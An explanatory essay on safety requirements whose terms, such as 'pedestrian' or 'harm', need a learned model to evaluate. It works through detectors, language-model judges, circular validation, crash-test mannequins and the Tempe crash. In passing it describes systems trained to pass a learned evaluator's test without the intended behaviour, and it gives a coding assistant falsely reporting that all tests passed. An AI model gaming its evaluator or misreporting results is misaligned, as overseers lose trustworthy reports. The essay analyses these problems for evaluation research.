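# Safety specifications whose terms only a learned model can evaluate

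## Why do some safety requirements need a learned model to interpret them?

A safety specification states what a system must or must not do, and people check the system's behaviour against it. Aircraft controls, braking systems and commercial chatbots all have them. Some specifications use only terms that a short computer program can test. Others use words such as "pedestrian", "harm" or "deception", for which nobody has managed to write such a program, so developers use a trained model to decide when the word applies. The rule meant to keep one learned system in check then depends on a second learned system, which can also be wrong.

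### What a check involves

The aviation standard ARP4754A, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes, defines a specification as a collection of requirements that together set the criteria for a system's functions and attributes. Checking a requirement means deciding whether each of its terms applies. For "the car must stop whenever the light is red", someone or something has to decide, for each moment of the drive, whether the light was red and whether the car stopped. Simple logic can then combine those decisions to determine whether the car met the requirement.

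Formal verification is the strictest form of checking. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property written in mathematics. The output is a yes, sometimes with a proof, or a no, usually with a counterexample: a run of the system that breaks the property. A successful proof covers every input the models allow, where a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. An emergency braking system gives a simple case, which Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write roughly as

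G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ]

G means "at all times", and Δ is a minimum safe distance. If the position readings are trustworthy, every term here is a number or a comparison of numbers.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in which safety requirements rarely start out as complete formal statements, even though verification needs properties, testing needs criteria, and run-time protection needs conditions to monitor.

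The system under verification is now often a neural network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes one as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and passes the results through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights from examples. Bollig gives two tiny networks with the same structure. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs, which a reader can confirm by hand. The second turns the inputs 4 and 9 into 9.026, but its weights are numbers such as 0.33 and 1.13, and a reader can't tell what function it computes. Practical networks have millions of weights like those in the second network.

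Verifiers can still prove simple properties of such networks. The usual example is robustness, which requires the network to assign a given image x* and every image x within some small distance ε of it to the same class. A verifier can check this property because it doesn't depend on what the image shows. For the same reason, a network can satisfy it while classifying every stop sign as a speed limit sign, as long as it also gives that class to all images within ε of the ones tested.

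### Three kinds of term

"Logs are kept for 24 months" can be verified with a fixed check, a procedure that settles a condition from stated facts without interpretation. A program compares each log's creation date with its deletion date. Auditors with the same records will reach the same answer. They might disagree about what counts as a log, but a list of file names settles that.

Interpreting a term such as "pedestrian" requires perception. People usually recognise a pedestrian at a glance, but a machine receives a grid of brightness values. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) illustrates the mismatch with the requirement "Always detect pedestrians", which an engineer has to trace to a network that processes raw pixels. Putting numbers into the requirement does not necessarily help. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*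 (2021) refines a pedestrian requirement into a rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The 10% limit is fixed, but to apply it, someone must already know where the pedestrian is.

Deciding whether a chatbot's answer about drug doses is harmful takes judgment, because it depends on who is asking, what else they could easily find, and how one weighs the benefit to most readers against the danger to a few. Two careful people can read the whole conversation and still disagree. Judging deception also involves a claim about a mind. If a coding assistant tells its user that all the tests passed when two had failed, the statement is false, but it is deceptive, as the word is ordinarily understood, only if the assistant in some sense registered the failures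 and was aiming to mislead. The transcript alone may not be enough to determine that.

The boundaries between these categories are vague. For example, a man might be sitting on his bicycle at a red light with one foot on the ground. Somebody has to decide whether he counts as a pedestrian, because a higher-resolution image will not settle it.

### The argument from the stop sign

Some safety requirements need a learned model to interpret them because people lack explicit definitions of their terms. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the standard explanation, using the requirement that a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. To state this as a constraint on the inputs and outputs of the car's network, an engineer would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs at the level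 of pixels. Anyone who could do that could turn the definition directly into a detection program, and nobody would need to train a detector. Bollig makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to specify "pedestrian" by looking for sufficient conditions (anything that meets them is a pedestrian) and necessary conditions (every pedestrian meets them). Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is close to sufficient. It is not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair, or with one arm, or with their head hidden behind a post is still a pedestrian. Being under eight feet tall is close to necessary but far from sufficient. Such partial conditions are useful, but a large gap remains between them. The sufficient condition also has a deeper problem, which Salay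 and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It replaces "pedestrian" with "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which nobody can define in terms of pixels either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the same regress in dictionary definitions, where "pedestrian" leads to "person" and "person" leads to "human".

Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples do not define a requirement's terms. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. A training set is finite and may not represent the situations the car will meet, so a model that fits it is correct only with respect to those examples.

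The stop-sign argument is a claim about difficulty, not a theorem; Xie and colleagues write "extremely difficult, if not impossible". It also doesn't imply that every trained network stands for something indefinable. Bollig's network, for example, computes the larger of two numbers, which has a one-line definition.

Strictly, the argument shows only that nobody has a definition of a stop sign that a person can read and recognise as what they meant. Training a detector does produce a definition of a sort, an enormously long formula over pixels that a computer can evaluate. But Salay and Czarnecki include among the properties any specification should have that a human should be able to grasp the limits of the set it describes. A detector with millions of weights fails that test, however accurate it may be.

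### A car that must brake for pedestrians

Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Let x be an image from a car's front camera and let f be the system under evaluation, here the network that drives the car, so that f(x) is a command such as "brake". Let C be the intended concept, what the authors of the specification mean by their term: C(x) is "yes" when the scene in front of the camera really does contain a pedestrian in the car's path. The requirement is then

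if C(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "brake".

Nobody can compute C. So engineers train a learned evaluator g, a model that outputs "yes" or "no" for each image, and check a different sentence:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "brake".

The two sentences give different results wherever g and C differ. If g misses a child half hidden by a parked van, the car can drive straight on and still pass. If g mistakes a shop-window mannequin for a person, a car that rightly keeps going will fail.

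Engineers could avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to keep its distance from every object, as in the braking formula above. Salay and Czarnecki give a reason to use the word anyway. People have intentions that the car cannot know, so their next movement is hard to predict, and the car should plan more cautiously around them than around things that only obey physics.

C depends on who wrote the requirement and for what purpose. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces the labelling rules that Waymo, the robotaxi company, wrote for its image data. Under these rules, a person on a kick scooter is a pedestrian but a person riding a bicycle is not, and mannequins, statues, posters and reflections do not count. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, includes upright cyclists among its targets, so a woman cycling past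 fits its concept but not Waymo's. Neither definition is mistaken, but a team that used a detector trained on Waymo's labels for a rule meant to protect cyclists as well as pedestrians would have the wrong g.

Industry already pairs f with g. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, which controls the car, and a Critic, which reviews driving logs, flags poor driving and supplies feedback for training the Driver. The Critic assesses driving quality in general, not only how the car drives around pedestrians. Waymo adapted both from the same underlying model.

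### Judges and monitors

A learned evaluator can take several forms. In a formal proof, it is a specification network, a neural network written into the property being proved. For text, it is usually a language-model judge. A language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the judge's job as evaluating another model's outputs, typically against criteria or a rubric. The developer puts the question, the answer and the written standard into one prompt and asks for a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three common formats. The judge may score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, choose the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. A developer can test a chatbot against "do not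 give harmful advice" this way, and g is then the judge together with its prompt.

A learned monitor is a trained classifier that watches a system's inputs, outputs or internal activity while the system runs. Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center give a worked example in which an experimental rover on a designated path must eventually reach a traffic cone. Their tools translate this requirement into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and then into an automaton, a small machine that steps through the images and checks whether the requirement holds. That check is fixed, but its input must include whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone in each image. To determine this, the researchers use CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how closely each image matches a caption for each condition, and they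 count a score above 0.4 as true.

The logic is exact, but the verdict still depends on a similarity score and a cut-off. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), which similarly builds monitors on learned representations, lists calibrating such thresholds to match the intended concept among the choices an engineer must make.

### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

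Measuring how well g tracks C requires cases where the right answer is known. In practice, people label a sample of images, and testers treat these reference labels as correct. Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. The evaluator flags 400 images, and 190 of them contain a stop sign. It therefore misses 10 stop-sign images, wrongly flags 210 others, and correctly leaves 590 unflagged.

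| | Label: stop sign | Label: no stop sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the image | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| Evaluator does not flag it | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the evaluator flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 590 of 800, or about 74%. Berry also reports precision, the share of flags that are right, which is 190 of 400, or 47.5%. Precision depends heavily on how common true cases are. If only 20 of the 1,000 images contained a stop sign and the evaluator kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 276 images and be right about 19 of them, a precision of 7%.

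Whether such numbers are good enough depends on the use. Berry imagines one program that collects stop-sign images for a training set and another that runs in a car. People have time to remove the first program's 210 false alarms, and checking 400 images is still quicker than checking 1,000. In the car, nobody has time to check, and needless stops can cause rear-end collisions.

All of these figures compare g with the labels, which are not the same as C. Labellers sometimes break their own rules. Vats, Rathee and Davis (2026), in *InsightSeg*, evaluate on 102 Waymo samples from which the curators had removed labels that departed from Waymo's written protocol. In other cases, there is no clear answer to record. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, discuss the common convention that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and not a rider,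 then show street images in which nobody can see the feet. They argue that more rules would cover more cases, but that no finite set covers all of them, and that annotators start to forget the rules as the guide gets longer.

Leaving ambiguous images out of the test makes a detector look better than it is. When Schwirten and colleagues removed highly ambiguous images from their test set, both of the detectors they had trained scored better on every performance measure. But the removed images disproportionately showed partly hidden people, whom a braking system also has to account for.

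## Where exactly is the circle, and is it always a fault?

Comparing a detector with human labels, even imperfect ones, is not circular, because the labels did not come from the detector. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the usual definition, that an argument is circular when someone assumes the conclusion while trying to prove it. Critics of learned evaluators often use the word more loosely, and it can then cover at least four kinds of dependence, two of which are not circular.

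### Four kinds of dependence

In the braking car example, f drives, g detects pedestrians, and C is whether a pedestrian is actually in the car's path. If the engineers drop C and define "pedestrian" in the specification as anything g flags, g can no longer make a mistake. If it misses the child behind the parked van, then by the new definition there was no pedestrian there. "g detects pedestrians accurately" has become true by definition, and anyone who offers it as a finding about the road is arguing in a circle. "f brakes whenever g outputs yes" is still a claim that a test could refute, but it is about g's output rather than about children in the road.

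A different dependence arises when the engineers keep C as the target but validate g only with other learned evaluators. Suppose they check g against a second detector, h, which they have checked against human labels. This is a chain of evidence that gets somewhat weaker at each link. But if the only reason to trust h is that it agrees with g, the validation is strictly circular. Adding more detectors doesn't help unless the chain eventually reaches something other than a detector.

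The evaluator and the car can also fail on the same cases. If neither f nor g detects the child, the car drives on and still passes the check, because g output "no". If f fails to brake in 50 of 1,000 scenes with pedestrians, and g misses exactly those 50, f passes the check in all 1,000. This may be the most dangerous of the four dependences, but it involves no circular reasoning. The two networks have the same gap, perhaps because they learned from similar images, and a person could find it with a labelled test set.

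Finally, the engineers may train f until its driving passes g's test, or try many versions of f and keep the one with the highest score from g. This is not circular, but it becomes a problem if the engineers then cite the result as evidence that the car is safe. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. If the rumour is true, the tales must be true, and if it is false, the jester must invent convincing ones. The king will hear much the same tales either way, so he learns nothing about the rumour. Likewise, if training succeeds, the car will pass g's test whether it brakes for pedestrians or only for whatever g happens to flag.

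These dependences can occur together. Waymo adapted its Driver and its Critic from one underlying model, and the Critic's feedback helps train the Driver, so the two models could share failures and the Driver could over-fit to the Critic. Waymo's safety case is still not circular as long as something other than the two models also checks the Critic.

### Chisholm's apples and Alston's goldfinch

Philosophers worried about the circle in validation long before anyone built detectors. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, takes his version from Montaigne. People need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones, but to know whether the procedure works, they must already know which appearances are true. Chisholm compares this with sorting apples, which is easy because everyone knows how a bad one looks and tastes. To sort beliefs, people need a method, then a method for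 choosing between methods, and so on.

Chisholm separates two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? A sceptic holds that we can't answer either one without first answering the other, so we can't answer either. A "methodist", in Chisholm's sense, starts with a criterion and sorts cases by it, while a "particularist" starts with clear cases and works out criteria that fit them. Chisholm sides with the particularists. He objects that the methodist's criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that its empiricist form rejects real knowledge along with false claims to it. Hume's criterion, for example, left people knowing about little except their own sensations. An engineer who used Salay and Czarnecki's list of body parts as the definition of a pedestrian would likewise exclude people in wheelchairs.

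Training a detector on labelled examples is particularism in practice. People point to images that plainly contain pedestrians, and engineers fit g to them. Chisholm concedes that this does not answer the sceptic, and that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". This is a small problem for an engineer when the label is obvious, as with a man walking over a crossing at noon, but a bigger one with the man sitting on his bicycle with one foot on the ground, because there the particularist has no clear case to start from.

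Alston looks at what happens when people use a source of belief to check itself. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston would check the report by looking, which means using sense perception to check sense perception. A camera wouldn't change this, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Suppose he checks a large sample of such reports, finds 97% of them true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because the conclusion is not among the premises. But anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source.

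Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Perhaps a person is justified in believing that there's a tree ahead simply because it looks that way and nothing counts against it. If so, they can have justified premises before they have any justified view about perception in general, and then use those premises to support one. The argument can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, since that person would reject the premises too. And no one can finish justifying every premise they use. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope, then tying down that rope with another, and so on.

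Alston himself later described the weakness of this position, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal-ball gazer can use its track record to show that it is. People ask about reliability to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and an argument equally available to both doesn't help them do that.

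### The gauge that certifies itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this worry with a step-by-step example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roxanne drives a car whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she has never checked that it is. She looks at the gauge, sees "F", and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "F" and the tank was full. After many days of this she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Every step seems acceptable under a theory on which any reliable process yields knowledge. Vogel thought the result was absurd and blamed the theory. Philosophers call the procedure bootstrapping.

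In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) runs the same test on his own colour vision. A helper holds up coloured cards. The first looks red, so he judges that it is red and records that his vision worked. He could know before seeing any cards that his vision would pass, and it would pass even if red things systematically looked green to him.

Titelbaum states the fault as a general rule that an investigation cannot support a conclusion it could not undermine. He calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation" and gives three conditions for such an investigation. She starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows in advance that nothing she finds will justify believing it unreliable. And she knows that, if it is reliable, she'll end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum argues that, except in a few special cases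 such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification never allows all three conditions to hold together.

In his version, Roxanne's brother drives the car or partly refills it every day before she looks, so she can learn nothing from the sequence of readings. Without her brother's interference, if the reading rose during a long drive with no stop for petrol, she would know that at least one reading was wrong. We can test a pedestrian detector in a similar way without labels. If it finds a person in one video frame, loses them in the next and finds them again a tenth of a second later, it was probably wrong about the middle frame. Both tests combine the instrument's own output with something else that people know, about petrol or about how quickly pedestrians can vanish, and the instrument can fail them.

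### A judge that scores itself 100%

A language-model judge makes Roxanne's procedure easy to automate. Suppose a developer gives a judge 200 chatbot answers and a written standard for harmful advice, and the judge flags 30. The developer then shows the judge each answer again, with the same standard and its earlier verdict, and asks whether the verdict was correct. If the model is deterministic and the new wording doesn't change its verdicts, it will confirm all 200. Now suppose careful people label the same answers and find 40 harmful ones, of which the judge had flagged 24.

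| Source of the reference labels | Harmful answers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's earlier verdicts | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| People | 40 | 24 | 6 | 60% | 96% |

The 100% result doesn't distinguish this judge from any other, because the developer has computed the share of answers for which g(x) = g(x), which is 100% for every function. A judge that flagged nothing would get the same result, and so would one that flagged every answer containing the letter q. Fumerton (2025), in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, argues that such second-order checks are acceptable only if they add nothing to the assurance people already had at the first level, and the developer's check adds nothing to it.

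A judge may give different verdicts on different runs, so self-grading might produce 96% instead. If two runs disagree on 8 of the 200 answers, and each answer is either harmful or not, one verdict in each of those 8 pairs is wrong. The two runs therefore contain at least 8 errors among 400 verdicts, or 2%. This sets no upper limit on errors, because the runs may share any number of mistakes. Cohen allows for a small gain in evidence like this in his card test. If the colours don't seem to flicker or change, he has some evidence about his vision, but far too little to call it reliable. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that this general kind of reasoning needs only modest restrictions, not a blanket ban. The 2% figure is a reason to agree with them, at least where a self-check could have given a bad result.

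### How thermometers got better without a standard

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists came to trust thermometers when they had nothing better to check them against. A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid. To convert that height into a temperature, its maker needs to know how the liquid expands as it warms. The obvious way to find out is to measure the liquid at several known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

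The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces Chang's comparison of thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. One could say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, so all three were right. This is like letting "pedestrian" mean whatever g flags, and it has the same drawback, since nobody could then ask which thermometer was most accurate.

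Scientists started with what people could observe without a thermometer, such as one bath feeling hotter than another, or water boiling. Neither is a perfect standard. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just left hot water and warm to one that has just left cold, and water turned out to boil at slightly different temperatures in different conditions. But these crude standards were good enough to build the first thermometers, which scientists then used to correct the standards. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

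In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes how he tested whether thermometers of one type still agreed with each other when he varied some detail of their construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. If two thermometers give different values for the same bath, at least one is wrong, so the mercury thermometers failed a test that they could have passed.

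Passing the test did not prove that air thermometers were correct. They might all have shared an error, and as Mapping Ignorance notes, someone could always think of another detail to vary. Stronger support came from thermodynamics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used it to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits him and James Joule with showing experimentally that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with that scale for practical purposes.

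Success at ordinary temperatures did not carry over to extreme ones. Regnault's comparisons went up to only about 340°C, according to the NYU notes, which also describe mercury freezing in Siberia and giving false readings. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of pottery kilns by the shrinkage of clay pieces. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and Chang judges that each of their standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The main evidence in their favour was that they agreed with one another, which counted for something because a clock and an air thermometer have little reason to go wrong in the same way.

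So the precedent depended on a starting point outside the instrument, on tests that an instrument could fail, and on methods with different sources of error. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a LessWrong discussion, describes two properties of materials that would have made the work easier, but neither held: mercury rising by the same amount for each equal step in temperature, and a scale that worked for one substance also working for the others.

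Pedestrian detectors are easier to check independently than language-model judges. People can identify clear cases by eye, and engineers can compare a camera-based detector with lidar, which measures distance by laser and fails for different reasons. Language-model judges are trained on heavily overlapping text, so two of them may agree because they share the same errors, as two mercury thermometers made from the same glass might. Neither "pedestrian" nor "harm" is much like temperature, where a later theory can show that an earlier measurement was wrong. Waymo and MOTChallenge classify a woman on a bicycle differently, and no later theory will show that one of them classified her wrongly.

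### The semantic laundering argument

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that when one language model's output is used to justify another's, better models and better calibration cannot remove the circularity. They describe a software agent with a tool named "risk_expert". The agent sends the tool a task, the tool passes it to a second language model, and that model returns an answer such as "High risk". The agent's software then records this answer as a tool result, just as it would record the result of a database query. They use "laundering" to mean that a model's guess is treated as an observation merely because it passed through an interface.

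Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem has three assumptions. The software treats what the agent writes and what its tools return as the same type of proposition. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool. Propositions that a model wrote can affect whether the software lets the agent assert something outright. Suppose the first model proposes p₁ and the second returns p₂, a comment on p₁. The software accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to set the status of p₁. One proposition has then helped license another of the same type, so Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the justification is circular. A stronger second model would not change this, because it also produces only propositions.

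The last step of the proof doesn't follow. It assumes that because p₁ and p₂ are the same type of thing, they come from the same epistemic process. Two witnesses' statements are also the same type of thing, yet a court can use one to check the other if the witnesses have not conferred. The reasoning would be circular if the reason for trusting p₂ depended on already trusting p₁ or the model behind it. That may well be true when both calls go to the same model, but the shared type does not establish it.

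Romanchuk and Bondar's claim about calibration fails by their own definitions. They hold that a step adds support for a proposition if it brings in new observations or externally validated rules, and a calibration set with human labels brings in new observations. In Berry's example, a flag raised the chance that an image contained a stop sign from 20% to 47.5%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to under 2%. Those figures rest on labels that did not come from the evaluator. As long as new images resemble the old ones, a flag is evidence of known strength. Romanchuk and Bondar's suggested rule would permanently mark every generating model's output as "weak", so a judge tested on thousands of cases would rank no higher than an untested one.

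A narrower version of their argument is right. Suppose developers replace g with a much better detector. The car will miss fewer children, but the developers have no measurement showing this until somebody tests the new detector. Improving a model can make its outputs true more often without giving anyone a better reason to believe them. Calibrating it on labels from another copy of the same model would not give them one either. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit the theorem to software that does not distinguish tools that observe the world from tools that generate text. Recording that difference is sensible advice, but it is harder to follow in a car, because their scheme counts a camera as an observer but has no obvious place for the network that interprets its images.

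### People learn to see, too

A defender of learned evaluators can reply that people are in the same position. Children learn to recognise other people, and adults check what they see only through more perception, by looking again or listening to what someone else says they saw. If that is good enough for the labellers, the defender can argue, a network should not be held to a higher standard.

This reply is partly correct. Nobody has validated human eyesight without using the senses, so anyone who rejects g because its validation ends in eyesight is objecting to nearly all knowledge, not to neural networks in particular. Cohen explains that if people had to show perception to be reliable before trusting it, they could never begin, because they can only show that by perceiving things. Developers therefore don't have to provide a proof that rests on no unproved assumptions.

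The reply does not excuse developers from checks that they could carry out. If it did, it would also excuse the crystal-ball gazer. Sense perception is plausibly basic in Alston's sense, because every good argument for its reliability uses it somewhere. A pedestrian detector is not basic, because somebody can check its output by looking at the image or walking round the van. Developers can therefore insist on an independent check for g without insisting on one for eyesight, which avoids an endless regress.

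Chisholm would trust the senses unless something about a particular occasion gave reason to doubt them, because people already know many things by using them. A newly trained detector has no such history, though one that people had checked over years of driving, on the kinds of road where it now operates, might have earned similar trust.

Human mistakes also tend to show up in ways that don't depend on the person's own judgment. Someone who fails to see a glass door walks into it. Feeling the bump is also perception, as Alston would point out, but touch can contradict sight, and the self-grading judge had no comparable way to contradict itself.

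The reply is weakest where people are unsure themselves. People can settle most disputes about whether a child was standing behind the van by going to look. If two careful readers disagree about whether an answer on drug doses is harmful, there may be no observation that would settle it.

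## Can the difficult term be replaced by something a fixed rule can check?

To test whether a new car brakes for pedestrians, regulators put a standard mannequin on a test track and see whether the car hits it. They don't have to define "pedestrian" in pixels or trust a detector. The mannequin is a surrogate, something that a fixed check can identify and that stands in for the intended concept. Surrogates cover a useful part of what people mean by "pedestrian", but much less of what they mean by "harm".

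### A mannequin in place of a pedestrian

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127), a US federal rule published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, contains two braking requirements for pedestrians. The general one requires a car to brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The standard defines "pedestrian test mannequin" but not "pedestrian". The second requirement, which testers can check directly, is that the car must not touch the mannequin in any of the standard's pedestrian tests.

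| Test | Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Mannequin's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight and dark |
| Crossing from the left | Adult | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Crossing from behind parked cars | Child | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Standing in the lane, facing away | Adult | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight and dark |
| Walking along the lane, away from the car | Adult | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight and dark |

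Daylight means at least 2,000 lux at the track surface and dark means at most 0.2 lux, with separate runs on low and high beams. Testers may pick any speed in the range, so manufacturers have to prepare for all of them. The child test resembles the case of the child behind the parked van. By geometry, the mannequin comes into view roughly 1.6 seconds before it reaches the middle of the car's path, when a car doing 50 km/h is about 22 metres away.

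The testers know where the mannequin is because they put it there, and they can easily tell whether the car touched it. These tests therefore don't need the learned evaluator g to recognise a pedestrian. The car itself still needs a detector to notice the mannequin, and to notice people on the road.

American law pushes regulators towards surrogates of this kind. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled for Chrysler in a dispute over crash-test dummies. In a paper on the dummies developed afterward, Rhule lists the conditions regulators then had to meet: repeated tests must give identical results, the tools must be demonstrably accurate, and compliance must be based on instrument readings, not human opinions. A rule that cars must "brake for anyone a reasonable person would call a pedestrian" would fail the last condition.

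A mannequin is a good surrogate only if it resembles a person in the ways that matter to the car. The federal definition, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, requires it to have the appearance and radar cross-section of a pedestrian. Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* that the international standard for these mannequins derives the acceptable range from measurements of real humans. The range is therefore based on people whom everyone would call pedestrians, which is another example of Chisholm's particularism.

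Rossman and colleagues also measured how well one adult and one child mannequin stayed within such a range. They took each mannequin apart and rebuilt it between sessions, and compared the readings with sample limits from the standard. For the adult mannequin facing away, readings from one radar sensor at a single height were within the limits 24% to 97% of the time, depending on the session. Averaging over three sensor heights narrowed this to 84% to 100%. Reference reflectors gave steady readings throughout, so Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the mannequins, which suggests that even a carefully specified surrogate can drift from its specification.

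UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and elsewhere, also uses pedestrian dummies. The American rule is stricter because it tests at higher speeds and allows no contact, according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which made the mannequins Rossman and colleagues tested.

Most manufacturers must comply with FMVSS 127 from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, proposed a delay to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay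 unnecessary and dangerous. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. Cars on sale now can fail tests like NHTSA's, so a pass would be informative, unlike Roxanne's checks on her petrol gauge.

### What a pass leaves out

To pass these tests, a car must avoid two types of mannequin in a few scenarios on a dry, nearly level track, without rain or fog. The child mannequin appears only in daylight, and no test includes a wheelchair user, a person lying in the road or a group. The mannequin standard that the rule uses covers an adult and a seven-year-old. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has since published a separate specification for infant and toddler mannequins, which FMVSS 127 does not use.

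How strongly these results support a claim of safety on real roads depends on whether the car responds to people as it does to mannequins. Because the specifications are public, a manufacturer could train its detector on many images of the approved mannequins and, perhaps without intending to, improve its test results more than its handling of pedestrians. This is the same problem as training the car against g, except that the target is a physical dummy.

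The rule also includes tests for false alarms. At 80 km/h, the car must not brake hard for a steel plate lying flat on the road or when it drives between two parked cars. Neither test includes anything shaped like a person, so a car that stops for posters and statues could pass. The rule requires cars to treat a mannequin as a person. Waymo's labelling rules don't count mannequins as pedestrians, so a car that braked only for pedestrians under those rules would hit the mannequin in the federal test.

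That result would be absurd, because the mannequin is a surrogate. The car's response to it is evidence of how the car responds to people, and the value of that evidence depends on the car being unable to distinguish the two. ISO (2018) specifies its pedestrian targets mainly for sensing technologies in common use at the time, so a car with a heat-sensitive camera might detect that the mannequin is cold.

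A fixed check can also be wrong. Six months after publishing FMVSS 127, NHTSA had to correct an error in the child test, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). People could find and fix that error by reading the rule, but they can't find and fix a detector's errors by reading its weights.

### The crash in Tempe

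Elaine Herzberg's death shows the appeal of a rule that requires a car to keep clear of every object, whatever its class. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

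The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then switched between the two several times before settling for a while on "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane and an "other" object to stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road.

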